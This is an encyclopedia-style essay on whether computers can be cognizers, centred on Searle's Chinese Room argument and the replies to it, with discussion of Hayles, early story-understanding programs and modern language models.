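# Whether Computers Are Cognizers: The Cognitive Spectrum and Searle's Chinese Room

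## What it means to call a computer a cognizer

A cognizer is anything that carries out cognition, which includes thinking, perceiving, learning and knowing. Some writers define cognition much more broadly than others. Everyone counts people as cognizers, and hardly anyone excludes apes or dogs. Whether computers are cognizers is disputed in the philosophy of mind, cognitive science and, more recently, literary theory. The most famous argument in this dispute is the Chinese Room, which the American philosopher John Searle published in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). It concludes that a computer running a program handles symbols without understanding them. The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles is among those who reject this view. She holds that cognition comes in degrees and that computers have some of it.

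Searle's article includes a story about a man who orders a hamburger in a restaurant. It arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or leaving a tip. Suppose someone gives the story to a chatbot such as ChatGPT and asks whether the man ate the hamburger, and the chatbot replies that he did not. The reply is correct, although the story doesn't state it; a human reader infers it from knowing what people generally do with burnt food. Searle, a functionalist and Hayles could all agree about what the chatbot wrote and still disagree about how to describe what it did. On Searle's view, it has understood nothing. A functionalist might say that it has understood the story, provided its inner workings have the right organisation, and Hayles would call what it did cognition.

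### Four questions about one answer

The question "Is it intelligent?" is difficult partly because it can mean several things. One is whether the machine behaves intelligently, which is a question about its output. In 1950, the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed that a computer should count as intelligent if it can pass for a person in written conversation. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report that the systems behind chatbots reliably pass short, controlled versions of this test.

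Whether the machine is a cognizer is a separate question from whether it processes information. Nobody in the dispute denies that it processes information, since it takes in characters, transforms them by a procedure, and outputs other characters, as a supermarket till does.

The dispute is mostly about whether the machine understands the story. Someone who understands it knows that the words are about a man, a meal and a grievance, beyond knowing which words tend to follow others. Another question is whether the machine is conscious, meaning whether it feels like anything to be that machine, and whether it feels, for example, any disgust at the thought of charred meat.

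People most easily confuse understanding with consciousness, and Searle's later statements encourage this. In 2010 he said the Chinese Room had shown that running a program is not enough for "consciousness or intentionality", whereas the original argument was about understanding. According to *The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the 1980 argument does not directly support the later wording. Someone who does not share Searle's view of how understanding and consciousness are connected can hold that either can exist without the other. A program might understand a story and feel nothing, while an elaborate robot might have the consciousness and desires of a dog without understanding a sentence.

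Human cognition can also occur without consciousness. In *Modes of Cognition*, an essay on chatbots, Hayles distinguishes conscious thinking, such as proving a theorem, from two faster processes beneath it. Implicit cognition runs practised skills, so an experienced driver can steer and brake while planning what to say at a meeting. Nonconscious cognition detects patterns, and lets a walker avoid stepping on a snake faster than conscious awareness would allow. According to Hayles, consciousness lags about half a second behind sensation, while implicit cognition acts within 200 milliseconds. She also cites experiments in which subjects looked at images containing subtle patterns amid visual noise. The subjects could not say what the patterns were, but their response times showed that they had learned to anticipate them.

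Whether to call all this "cognition" depends partly on how the word is defined. *Offloading Cognition onto Cognitive Technology* (Dror and Harnad, 2009) defines cognizing as a mental state, such as thinking, understanding or knowing. On this account, a system without mental states can contribute to somebody's cognition, as a notebook contributes to memory, without being a cognizer. Hayles defines cognition as a process that interprets information in contexts that connect it with meaning, and her definition does not mention mental states. The chatbot would therefore need a mind to count as a cognizer under Dror and Harnad's definition, but not under Hayles's. Two people can disagree about whether computers are cognizers while agreeing on everything about computers. Only some of the dispute is of this kind, but it helps to ask whose definition is in use.

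### Symbols, meaning and function

Philosophers use two terms from linguistics to distinguish handling words from understanding them. Syntax is the form of symbols and the rules for handling them, while semantics is what the symbols mean. A typesetter who knows no Hungarian can set a page of Hungarian without a mistake, notice a missing bracket and put a list of names in alphabetical order, all by attending to shapes and rules. But the typesetter can't tell whether the page is a love letter or a tax form. If a computer has syntax but no semantics, it is in the typesetter's position with every language it handles.

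Intentionality is the property of being about something, and it has no special connection with doing things on purpose. A craving for chocolate is about chocolate, and a thought about Harry Potter is about Harry Potter even though he doesn't exist. The word "milk" on a shopping list is about milk because the shopper uses it that way. Philosophers call intentionality original if a system has it by itself, and derived if it comes from users or makers. Searle used derived intentionality to explain why people say that a thermostat "perceives" the temperature. He argued that tools are extensions of people's purposes, so people find it natural to speak as if the tools had mental states of their own. The question about the chatbot is whether the word "hamburger" in its reply is about hamburgers only because somebody reads it that way.

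Functionalism is the theory that a mental state is defined by its causal role, much as a doorstop is whatever holds a door open, whether a rubber wedge or a brick. Roughly, a state is pain if injury causes it and it causes wincing and attempts to get away. Nerve tissue plays this role in humans, but other things could too. An attraction of the theory is that it allows an extraterrestrial with quite different anatomy to be in pain, and it leaves the same possibility open for a machine. In a narrower version, the computational theory of mind, the role that counts is a role in processing information, which makes it easy to conclude that computers could think.

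### From the paper machine to the language model

A program is a list of instructions so explicit that a person or machine can follow them without knowing what they are for. A ticket machine or a clerk can apply the rule "If the passenger is under twelve, halve the fare" without knowing the reason for it. A program doesn't require electronics. In "Intelligent Machinery", a paper of 1948, Turing described what he called a paper machine, a set of instructions in ordinary language that a person works through by hand, and he wrote one that played chess. The person need not know how to play, or even that the game is chess, and a string such as "N–QB7", which records a knight's move, can be meaningless to them. During the Second World War, Turing had written similar instructions for the human "computers" who helped to decipher German messages and did not have to know what their calculations achieved.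 If a paper machine's moves are good, is the chess player the operator, the operator together with the instructions and the paper, or nobody?

In the 1970s, a group around Roger Schank at Yale wrote programs that processed stories. The programs relied mainly on scripts, which are stored outlines of familiar kinds of events. A restaurant script lists the steps of going in, being seated, reading the menu, ordering, eating, paying and leaving. In *What Makes SAM Run?*, Wendy Lehnert explained how the group's program SAM (Script Applier Mechanism) used this script. In one of her examples, John orders lobster, is served quickly, leaves a large tip and goes. SAM matched each sentence to a step of the script and filled in the steps the story skipped, including eating. When asked what John ate, it printed "Lobster".

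Some answers required more than filling gaps. A bare "No" would have been a correct but unhelpful answer to "Did the waiter give John a menu?" Lehnert's rule separated what the script fixes from what it leaves open. A restaurant customer can expect a menu, but either the waiter or the hostess may bring it, so the program treated the question as one about who brought the menu and answered that the hostess had. It answered "why" questions using a small hierarchy of goals: the hostess gave John a menu so that he could order, and he went to the restaurant so that he could eat.

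SAM even handled a story much like Searle's. *Understanding Connected Text*, a set of university lecture slides, reproduces a session in which John is served a burnt hamburger and leaves. Asked why John didn't eat it, SAM answered, "Because the hamburger was overdone." The slides also include a mistake by FRUMP, another script-based program. Given the headline "Pope's death shakes the Western Hemisphere", FRUMP reported that the Pope had died and that there had been an earthquake. One mistake does not settle much, since people misread headlines too, but it illustrates how a program could have a script for earthquakes and no sense of when to use it.

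Searle objected to how the programs were described. Schank and Abelson (1975) wrote in *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* that SAM could use scripts "to understand", and their 1977 book, *Scripts, plans, goals, and understanding*, opened with the problem of making sense of what one hears, sees or is told, which they thought people and machines shared. Searle accepted weak AI, his name for the use of computers as tools for studying the mind. He rejected strong AI, the thesis that running the right program is enough for having a mind, so that a program like SAM would literally understand the restaurant story. His reply, the Chinese Room, puts a person who knows no Chinese in the computer's place, following rules for Chinese symbols much as Turing's operator follows rules for chess. The journal printed the article with comments from 27 researchers, and Searle was still restating the argument thirty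 years later. He died on September 17, 2025 (Robert Lawrence Kuhn, *John Searle (1932-2025)*).

In 2009 Hayles examined Searle's thought experiment in *Distributing/Disturbing the Chinese Room*, an essay for the National Humanities Center. She focused less on refuting Searle than on questioning his assumptions, especially that knowing Chinese must be something inside one person's conscious mind. She treated the whole room as a single extended system and spoke of its cognition, a term she chose because it is broader than consciousness. Her book *Unthought* (2017) defined cognition in terms of interpretation and meaning. By 2019 she was arguing, in *Literary Texts as Cognitive Assemblages*, that it was time to take seriously the idea that computers are cognizers. In another article, *Can computers create meaning*, she objected to the view that they are "mere calculators".

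In 2009 Hayles could still call the strong AI programme a widely acknowledged failure. The language models that answer the hamburger question today work very differently from SAM. A language model is an artificial neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. Millière and Buckner describe how training, rather than a programmer, sets these weights. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. After "To be or not to", for instance, it should give "be" a high probability. An automatic procedure measures the prediction's error, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. To write, the model picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and starts again from the longer text.

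The model produced by this stage is good at continuing text and poor at following instructions. Developers turn it into a chatbot by training it further on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its answers. The chatbot contains no restaurant script that a programmer could open and read. Whatever corresponds to the fact that customers refuse burnt food is spread across the weights. But running the model is entirely arithmetic, which a person with unlimited patience could in principle do on paper, so Turing's question about the chess player can still be asked.

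Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for concluding from a language model's training that it only predicts tokens and therefore cannot reason or understand. This confuses the objective that shaped the system with a full account of what the system does. But a correct answer to Searle's hamburger question is weak evidence that a chatbot understands, because the example has been in print since 1980 and the chatbot's training text may well have included both the question and the answer.

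There are four main positions on whether computers are cognizers. Searle's position, biological naturalism, is that specific biological powers of the brain cause minds, and that no computer understands anything merely by running a program. Functionalists hold that a computer with the right internal organisation would understand, whatever it was made of. Hayles treats cognition as a spectrum, with bacteria, plants and simple programs near the bottom, human beings far up it, and computers at various points in between. The fourth position restricts cognition to living things, including bacteria, and so excludes every computer built so far. Its defenders draw on biosemiotics, the study of signs and meaning in organisms, which is also one of Hayles's main sources.

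## Searle's case that running a program is not understanding

Searle tested a theory of the mind by asking what it would be like if his own mind worked as the theory describes. According to strong AI, having a mind means running the right program, so Searle imagined running one himself, by hand, in a language he did not know. He chose Chinese, which was "meaningless squiggles" to him and which he was not confident he could tell from Japanese.

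### The hamburger question in Chinese

Searle sits in a locked room with a large batch of Chinese writing. People outside pass in a second batch, with rules in English for connecting its symbols to those in the first, and then a third, with more English rules that tell him what symbols to pass back. All the rules identify symbols purely by their shapes. Searle doesn't know that the people outside call the three batches "a script", "a story" and "questions", or that they call the symbols he passes back "answers" and the English rules "a program". The arrangement copies the Yale programs, with the first batch in place of their restaurant script.

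Suppose the story is the one about the burned hamburger, and the question is whether the man ate it. Searle sees a row of shapes, which he looks up in a numbered chart. The question contains shapes 17 and 40, so he follows a rule to look for 40 in the second batch, where he finds it next to shape 88. Following another rule, he searches the first batch for a row that contains 17, 40 and 88. That row ends in shape 5, so he copies shape 5 onto a slip of paper and pushes it under the door. Shape 17 means "eat" in Chinese, 40 means "hamburger", 88 means "burned" and 5 means "no". A Chinese speaker outside therefore reads a correct answer, but Searle does not know what the exchange was about.

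A program that could pass for a native speaker would need far more rules than this, and more complicated ones. Searle allows his opponents any program they like. He supposes that the rules are so good, and he becomes so skilled at following them, that nobody outside the room can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

He also supposes that the people outside send in stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. To them, his answers in the two languages are equally good, but he understands only the English. Searle concludes that understanding can't consist in giving the right answers. It can't consist in running the program either, because in the Chinese case he has everything a program could give him and still understands none of the Chinese.

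Some people who heard the example objected that understanding comes in degrees, and that whether to use the word is sometimes a matter of choice. Searle agreed, noting that he understood French less well than English, and German less well than French. But he thought some things clearly had no understanding, such as his car and his adding machine, and he included the programmed computer among them. He wrote that its understanding is not partial but "zero". So he could not have accepted a compromise in which computers understand a little.

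### The narrow argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a narrow argument, which stays close to the story of the room, from a broader one about symbols and meaning. The narrow argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
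3. Therefore, strong AI is false.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. Searle took the first premise from his opponents, who held that the program matters and the hardware does not, so he could fairly apply its "anything" to a man with a rule book. In *Can Computers Think?*, a chapter of his book *Minds, Brains and Science* (1984), he pointed out that strong AI has the same implication for a computer built from old beer cans and powered by windmills. If it ran the right program, it would have to have a mind, not just possibly have one, because on this view running the right program is all there is to having a mind. A single system that runs the program without understanding would therefore refute strong AI.

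The room story supports the second premise. It is hard to deny that the man in the room doesn't know what shape 40 means. Whether he is the one who would have to understand Chinese is more open to dispute. According to the most common objection, the systems reply, the whole room understands Chinese even though the man does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and still not understand a word.

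The narrow conclusion is only that no computer understands Chinese simply because of the program it runs. This leaves open whether some computer understands Chinese and whether programs have any part in human understanding. Searle took Schank's supporters to be claiming both that the machine understands stories and that its program explains how people do. He admitted that he had no proof against the second claim. People might run a program and have something else as well, but he called this an "empirical possibility" that nobody had given him any reason to believe.

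### From one room to every program

In 1984 Searle began to present the argument as a short derivation from general principles, and he repeated it for a wider audience in *Scientific American*. The version that Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, gave there has three axioms and a conclusion:

1. Computer programs are formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
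3. Syntax by itself is neither the same thing as semantics nor sufficient for it.
4. Therefore, programs are neither the same thing as minds nor sufficient for them.

The first axiom comes from the definition of a program. A typical instruction for one of Turing's abstract machines might be to print a 0, move one square left and erase a 1. The digits can represent anything, so the same machine can do accounts and play chess. The second axiom is that thoughts are about things.

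The Chinese Room doesn't support either of these, and Searle didn't think they needed support. It bears on the third, but he was inconsistent about how. In *Scientific American* he said the room had demonstrated the axiom, then added that it was at one level true by definition, and later called it a logical truth. In *Can Computers Think?* he says the purpose of the story is to "remind us of a fact that we knew all along".

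If Searle meant the axiom as a logical truth, the story only illustrates it, and the argument would be just as good without the story. But if the axiom needs a demonstration, the story may be too limited to provide one. It describes one person who handles symbols without learning their meanings. That is a good reason to think that following rules for symbols does not automatically teach the rule-follower what they mean, but a weaker reason to think that no process of handling symbols, however large and however organised, could produce understanding in anything.

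Searle gave a further argument for the axiom when the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland accused him of assuming what he had to prove. He imagined that the man in the room treats the Chinese symbols as moves in a game of chess, while someone looking in through the window can read them as predictions about the stock market. He argued that nothing in the symbols' shapes or in the rules favours the Chinese, chess or stock market reading over the others, so any meaning must come from the people who interpret them.

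In practice, the chess reading would be hard to sustain, because it would have to make sense of thousands of slips and the rules that connect them, whereas almost any reading can be made to fit three or four slips. Still, Searle needs only one rival reading that fits all the slips and rules, and nothing in the idea of a formal rule excludes one. A more promising objection to Searle is that something besides the rules fixes the meaning, such as a robot's cameras and arms. Searle replied that the cameras would only send the man more symbols.

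### Computation and its observers

Until then, Searle had taken for granted that a computer at least has syntax. In March 1990 he told the American Philosophical Association that this was a mistake. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, the published version of that address, Searle (1990) argued that computation exists only relative to an observer. A home computer physically contains voltages, which count as 0s and 1s only by convention. For example, 4 volts might count as a 1 and 7 volts as a 0.

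The convention could have been different, and it need not involve electricity. Searle borrowed the philosopher Ned Block's example of a computer whose switches are cats straining on leashes towards mice. He contrasted computers with carburettors, which can be made from brass or steel but not from pigeons, because a carburettor has to physically mix fuel and air. A computer only needs states that somebody can treat as symbols.

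Searle concluded that almost anything could count as a computer. He said that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. A big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs. On this view, calling the brain a computer is uninformative, because the stomach and the state of Kansas are computers too.

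Searle admitted that a stricter definition of computation might exclude the wall. It could require that each state of the machine cause the next, and that people be able to control and reprogram it. But he thought this left the main problem unsolved. Explorers might discover a rock shaped like a chair, but it functions as a chair only for someone who uses it as one. Similarly, scientists might find a pattern of events in the brain that matches a program, but the pattern would be a computation only for someone who interpreted it that way. A laptop's user does this interpreting, and Searle asked who the user would be if the brain were a computer. He compared the claim that the visual system computes distances to a claim that a nail computes how far to travel into the wood.

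This argument is separate from the Chinese Room, and Searle remarked that he "should have seen it ten years ago". He had already argued that a computer has symbols and rules but no meanings, and he now argued that even the symbols and rules depend on an observer. The man in the room is an exception because he reads the rules and consciously follows them. An electronic computer, according to Searle, literally follows no rules, though people have designed it to behave as if it did.

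The later argument is probably the weaker of the two, and it loses most of its force if the stricter definition is right. Unlike a wall, a laptop responds systematically to key presses. Pressing a key changes what it does next, and a different key would have changed it differently, whether or not anybody is watching. An observer may still be needed to call the laptop's states symbols, but a functionalist can give up the word "symbol" and talk about what causes what.

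Searle had already argued that describing both computers and brains as processing information doesn't show that they have something special in common. A computer that receives "2 plus 2 equals?" will print "4", but in his view it has no idea that "4" means four, or means anything. If "information processing" means what people do when they think about arithmetic, which involves knowing what the numerals mean, then computers don't do it, he argued. If it means taking something in, transforming it and putting something out, then stomachs and hurricanes do it too.

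### What brains have that programs lack

Searle did not think that minds require anything beyond physics. He said that a machine could think, because human beings are machines and they think. An artificial machine could think too, if it had neurons sufficiently like ours. He also allowed that very different materials might work. If Martians evidently had mental states and their heads turned out to contain only green slime, then green slime could produce a mind. In 1990 he called the question of whether people could build a thinking machine "up for grabs".

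Searle's own theory, biological naturalism, starts from the claim that brains cause minds. One of his examples was thirst, at least some kinds of which arise when angiotensin II makes certain neurons fire in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain. In his view, the feeling of thirst is both a result of that process and a feature of the brain in which it occurs, just as digestion happens in a stomach. He expected understanding to have the same general kind of cause, and he thought it was as natural a biological product as milk or bile.

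*Can Computers Think?* argues that if brains cause minds, anything else that causes minds must have causal powers at least equal to those of brains. Similarly, a diesel engine can drive a car as fast as a petrol engine only if it has at least as much power. The comparison leaves open how the engine works, but Searle had already argued that programs do not produce minds by themselves. He inferred that an artificial brain would need the relevant powers of real brains, and that no amount of programming could supply them on its own.

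Searle thought strong AI appealed to people partly because they confused simulating a process with producing it. A computer simulation of a storm doesn't make anything wet, and a simulation of a stomach, however accurate, would not digest a pizza. He saw no reason why a simulation of understanding should produce understanding. He thought programming a computer to print "I love you, Suzy" would bring it no closer to loving her.

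These examples assume an answer to the disputed question. A simulated storm leaves people dry because rain is water, and the program produces none. But if a computer simulates a person adding up a customer's bill, the total is a real total. Whether understanding is more like rain or more like addition depends on what understanding is, which the storm example doesn't establish. Searle would say that even the total is a total only for the customer, which takes the argument back to whether symbols have any meaning for the machine.

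Searle also never identified the causal powers that matter. In *The Problem of Consciousness*, he attributed both the smell of a flower and thoughts about geometry to varying rates of neuron firing. But a rate of firing is a pattern in time, and other materials can produce patterns in time. He needs to explain what a brain has besides the pattern, and he left that to neuroscience. Until someone identifies those powers, his theory provides no test for whether a particular silicon device understands anything. It implies only that knowing which program the device runs isn't enough to answer the question.

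Searle also accused his opponents of dualism, the view that the mind is separate from the body. The charge was provocative because AI researchers regularly attacked dualism themselves. He pointed out that if the same mind could run on neurons, silicon or beer cans, then it had no essential connection with any of them. Strong AI isn't dualism in the traditional sense, since it doesn't require a soul. But Searle was right that it treats the biology of the brain as an incidental detail of how minds are built, and he thought that was an odd position for anyone who took the mind to be part of nature.

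### From syntax to stochastic parrots

By syntax, Searle meant any operation on symbols that ignores what they mean, and matching patterns is only one such operation. A chess program that examines millions of positions, compares their values and discards the bad ones does much more than match patterns, but Searle's argument still applies to it. People now often dismiss chatbots by saying that they "only match patterns", which sounds like Searle's argument but is narrower. His popular versions of the argument encourage the association, because in them the man follows a sample rule to take a "squiggle-squiggle" sign from one basket and put it next to a "squoggle-squoggle" sign from another.

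The best-known version of the looser claim comes from Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. The paper was largely about the social and environmental harms of ever larger language models, but its title gave critics a name for the models. A stochastic parrot puts words together according to probabilities about how they combine, "without any reference to meaning". In an interview with Tech Brew, *Inside a Hot-Button Research Paper* (2021), the linguist Emily Bender explicitly connected the metaphor with pattern recognition, saying that the model reproduces patterns from its training data.

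The paper gives several reasons for denying that language models understand, and only some of them resemble Searle's. One theoretical reason is that a language pairs forms with meanings, but the text used to train a model contains only the forms, so the model has no access to the meanings. This is close to the position of the man in the room, although it concerns what the model learned from, while Searle's argument concerns what any program can do. If developers trained a model on something besides text, the paper's objection would need revising, but Searle's would not.

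Another reason is experimental. Bender, Gebru and colleagues held that "no actual language understanding is taking place" when models do well on comprehension tests, and cited studies in which researchers had removed accidental clues from the tests. If the right answers in a test happen to contain the word "not" more often than the wrong ones, a model can score well by looking for "not". Such evidence is useful, but it concerns particular models and tests, and it counts for less against a model that still does well once the clues are gone. Searle's argument doesn't depend on mistakes, because the man in the room makes none.

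The paper also explains why readers find meaning in the output. People reading a text automatically imagine a writer who has beliefs and intentions and shares some knowledge with them, even when the writer is a stranger. In one example, GPT-3 received a few questions and answers about a Russian mercenary group and then produced a detailed biography of its leader. The biography seems coherent, but the paper argues that the coherence comes from the reader, since GPT-3 has no intention to communicate and no model of the world. Searle had similarly argued that the meaning of a computer's symbols is in the minds of its programmers and users.

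Bender has continued to defend the metaphor. Her list of publications, *Media*, includes a March 2026 article with Alex Hanna in the Italian newspaper *Linkiesta*, under the heading "statistical imitation". AInauten's *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on “Stochastic Parrots”* summarises her June 2026 interview with *IEEE Spectrum*, in which she said that she had meant the phrase to describe language models that generate text, rather than AI in general, and that it was not an insult.

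Bender went much further in a lecture at Harvey Mudd College, reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*. She said that when a language model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared using one to consulting a Magic 8 ball. The comparison is poor because a language model's answer depends in detail on the question, while a Magic 8 ball's doesn't depend on it at all. She may have meant that predicting text is not the same as aiming at the truth, which reasonably describes the first stage of training. But a model that reliably answers questions correctly isn't doing so by luck, any more than the man in the Chinese room is.

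### When nobody writes the rules

Searle wrote in 1980 about programs whose rules people had written. Language models learn from data, which raises the question of whether his argument applies to them. He considered an early form of this question in 1990, about neural networks whose units work at the same time. He imagined a "Chinese gym" full of men who speak only English, each doing the job of one part of the network. None of them understands Chinese. Searle argued that the network can't compute anything the original room could not, because one man could do all the calculations in sequence. He granted that a large enough gym might develop mental features that no individual in it had, but said that this would have nothing to do with its computations.

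His reply extends easily to a language model, since the man in the room could do all of the model's arithmetic by hand, including the arithmetic used to train it. After working through millions of Chinese texts, he might notice that shape 40 often appears near shape 88. On Searle's view, he would still not know that either shape has anything to do with food.

Any borrowed meaning in a language model, however, comes from a different source. Someone at Yale wrote the restaurant script and knew what a restaurant was, so Searle could say that the program's symbols were about restaurants because its authors used them that way. A language model has no such author, so if its words have only derived intentionality, they must get it from the people who wrote the training text and the people who read the answers.

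Reading a hand-written program can show whether it only matches patterns, but for a trained network that claim is a guess about what the training produced, and experiments can show it to be wrong. Suppose researchers found that a model reading a restaurant story kept track of who had ordered, eaten and paid, and used this to answer questions about stories unlike any in its training data. That would be strong evidence that the model does more than match patterns. Searle could accept the finding and still say it showed only that the model's syntax was more complicated than people had thought.

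## The functionalist case that a computer could understand

Most functionalists agree with Searle that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, but they deny that his ignorance counts against strong AI. They also use "understand" in its ordinary sense, in which people understand stories, not in the loose sense in which an automatic door "understands" that somebody is coming.

Functionalists can attack either premise of the narrow argument. The first is that if strong AI is true, whatever runs the right program comes to understand Chinese. The second is that Searle could run the program without coming to understand Chinese. A successful objection to either premise would undermine this argument against strong AI, but it wouldn't by itself show that strong AI is true or that the room understands anything.

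### The man and the room

According to the systems reply, the whole system in the Chinese room understands Chinese. That system includes the man, a ledger of rules, data banks of Chinese symbols, pencils and scratch paper. The man acts as the central processing unit, the chip that carries out a computer's instructions, and nobody who hopes to build a thinking computer expects that one chip to think.

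In a 1995 chapter (quoted at length in Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Block's Reply*), the philosopher Ned Block distinguished a negative and a positive claim in this reply. The negative claim is that what is true of a part may not be true of the whole. For example, Bill's company may have sold uranium to North Korea even if Bill never has. Similarly, the man's failure to understand Chinese doesn't imply that the system fails to. The positive claim, that the system does understand Chinese, needs much more support, and Searle complained that his critics simply assumed it.

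The philosopher Jack Copeland defends only the negative claim, which he calls the logical reply. In his example, a clerk has no taxable assets in Japan, but his organisation may have some. Robert Damper objects in *The Chinese Room Argument: Dead but Not Yet Buried* that an organisation can have assets only because company law lets it act like a person, and no such law applies to rooms. That is true, but Copeland needs only one case where this kind of inference from part to whole fails. Searle then has to explain why it should succeed for understanding.

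Searle described a version of the Chinese Room in which the man memorises everything. He argued that there then "isn't anything in the system that isn't in him", so if the man doesn't understand Chinese, neither does the system.

Having something inside you is different from being it. If a man swallows a watch, he contains all its parts, and it may keep perfect time without his knowing what time it is. Block argued that the ledger and scratch paper are still parts of a system after Searle's man memorises them, although they are harder to see. The man now copies symbols from one place in his memory to another instead of from one piece of paper to another.

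Block also imagined the man running the memorised program as a nine-to-five job. During working hours he responds to everything as the program dictates. If someone speaks to him in English, he asks them in Chinese to speak Chinese, or says "No speak English" in a poor accent, as the simulated Chinese speaker would. At five o'clock he stops, and reacts to Chinese like anyone else who knows only English. According to the systems reply, two intelligent systems share his body, and the man's being unaware of the other system's thoughts doesn't show that it has none. Block pointed out that in real cases of multiple personality, one personality is often unaware of the others.

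Searle had already considered the idea of two subsystems in 1980 and replied that they were "not even remotely alike". The English one, he said, knows that the story is about restaurants and hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. However, this describes what the man knows about the Chinese symbols. If there is a second system in his head, it may know more than he does, and he can't find out by introspection.

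Searle's better objection was that nobody had given him a reason to believe in the second system. The only evidence for it was that a program produced the right answers. He argued that, by the same reasoning, stomachs and livers would have understanding. He was equally scornful of the computer scientist John McCarthy, who had written that machines as simple as thermostats can have beliefs. Searle thought that a theory on which minds are everywhere can't explain what distinguishes minds from other things.

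Functionalists need not accept that stomachs understand, because strong AI requires the right program, and no stomach answers questions about a story. The systems reply therefore avoids that absurd conclusion, but this doesn't show that the right program would be enough for understanding. The reply challenges Searle's use of the premise that he himself doesn't understand Chinese. To refute strong AI, he must show that whatever the program is supposed to give understanding to lacks it. He has shown only that the man in the room lacks it, which leaves open whether the system understands.

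A few critics even doubt that the man would remain ignorant. Damper learned multiplication tables by rote as a child and felt that he understood multiplication better the more he used them. He admits that a schoolchild has a teacher who encourages understanding, while the man in the room doesn't even know that he is answering questions. He argues more persuasively that memorising and running such a program is so far beyond human abilities that nobody knows what it would be like, yet Searle relies on readers being sure that they know.

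### One program, two speakers

According to the virtual mind reply, a running program might create a mind that is neither the computer nor the whole system. In the same way, a video game can include a clever character who speaks Chinese and a stupid one who speaks only English, and neither is the console. Several of Searle's critics suggested this reply in 1980, and the philosopher David Cole later developed it.

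Cole thought Searle had said too little about the conversation. Schank's programs answered questions about people in restaurants, which made it easy to overlook who was answering. A program that could pass for a native speaker would also have to answer "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not give Searle's height or describe his breakfast. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle's beliefs and memories would play no part in producing them, and his industriousness is the only trait of his that would matter.

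Cole then considered a single program that answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. To fill in the details, suppose the Chinese answers seem to come from a retired schoolteacher in Chengdu who never married and knows no Korean. The Korean answers seem to come from a young fisherman in Busan who remembers his wedding and knows no Chinese. If both sets of answers express real understanding, the argument runs as follows:

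1. One mind understands Chinese but not Korean, and one understands Korean but not Chinese.
2. No mind can both understand Korean and not understand it, so there are two minds.
3. There is only one man in the room, and only one system consisting of the man, the rules and the paper.
4. Two different minds can't both be identical to one thing, and neither mind has a better claim than the other to be the man or the system.
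5. Therefore, neither mind is the man, and neither is the whole system.

According to the virtual mind reply, Searle could run the program without coming to understand Chinese, but strong AI doesn't imply that whatever runs the program understands. Supporters of strong AI can claim instead that running the program creates a mind that understands Chinese, and Searle's ignorance of the language is no evidence against that. If this reply is right, Searle and defenders of the systems reply were both wrong to look for understanding in whatever runs the program.

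The argument rests on the assumption that the answers express understanding. If they do, it shows whose understanding it would have to be, but it doesn't show that any such mind exists. It also depends on taking the answers at face value. A novelist can write convincing dialogue for two characters with incompatible memories without creating two minds, and a spy who speaks fluent Korean can deny knowing a word of it. Perhaps one system knows everything in both sets of answers and uses different parts in each language. A chatbot such as ChatGPT can play both the schoolteacher and the fisherman on request, but that doesn't settle which description is correct.

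Searle's objection to subsystems also applies to virtual minds, because they would have no more access to the symbols' meanings than the man does. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, who shares many of Searle's doubts, imagined expanding the room to the size of India and having India's people do the processing. He found it very implausible that this would produce a disembodied understanding that had no effect on anybody's consciousness.

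Cole answered this kind of incredulity by imagining that each of his own neurons was conscious. The neurons would find it hard to believe that their combined activity produced a person who understood English, especially if they thought only in Chinese, but they would be wrong. This doesn't prove that a crowd of people could produce a mind, but it is a good reason not to trust the crowd's opinion about whether it has produced one.

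### A brain made of water pipes

The systems and virtual mind replies include little detail about what the program does. In the brain simulator reply, the program simulates every neuron firing in the brain of a native Chinese speaker while she reads the hamburger story and answers questions about it. According to this reply, if the computer goes through the same sequence of firings as her brain, anyone who denies that it understands the story should also deny that she does.

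Searle thought this was an odd argument for a supporter of strong AI, whose theory was meant to explain the mind without any knowledge of how the brain works. He imagined the man operating a set of water pipes instead. Each connection between pipes corresponds to a synapse, or junction between neurons, in the Chinese speaker's brain. When a question arrives, the man looks up which valves to open and close, and the answer comes out at the other end. Searle said that neither the man nor the pipes understood Chinese, and that it would be absurd to think the two together did. To anyone who insisted that they did, he replied that the man could work the pipes in his imagination. Searle concluded that the simulation copies the formal pattern of the neuron firings but leaves out the brain's power to cause understanding.

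In the original room, Searle could report from his own point of view that he understood nothing. With the waterworks, as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, he relies on a general sense that such things don't understand. The philosopher Gottfried Leibniz used a similar image in his *Monadology*, where he imagined enlarging a thinking machine until a visitor could walk into it, as into a mill, and find only parts pushing on one another. But a visitor to an enlarged brain would find only cells passing chemicals to each other, and brains do understand things. The inventor Ray Kurzweil turned Searle's argument around by saying that if meaningless parts ruled out understanding, human brains could not understand either.

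The brain simulator reply by itself does little to challenge the premise that Searle could run the program without coming to understand Chinese, since he could turn valves for years without learning any. It needs the systems reply or the virtual mind reply to identify who understands. But it does give a reason to expect understanding from this program, because the same pattern of activity accompanies understanding in the Chinese speaker.

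A gradual version is a stronger challenge to Searle. Commenting on his article in 1980, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined replacing more and more of someone's brain cells with chips that respond to each input exactly as the original cells did. On Searle's view, he wrote, the person would probably keep talking as before but "would eventually stop meaning anything by it", a consequence Pylyshyn intended to be awkward for Searle.

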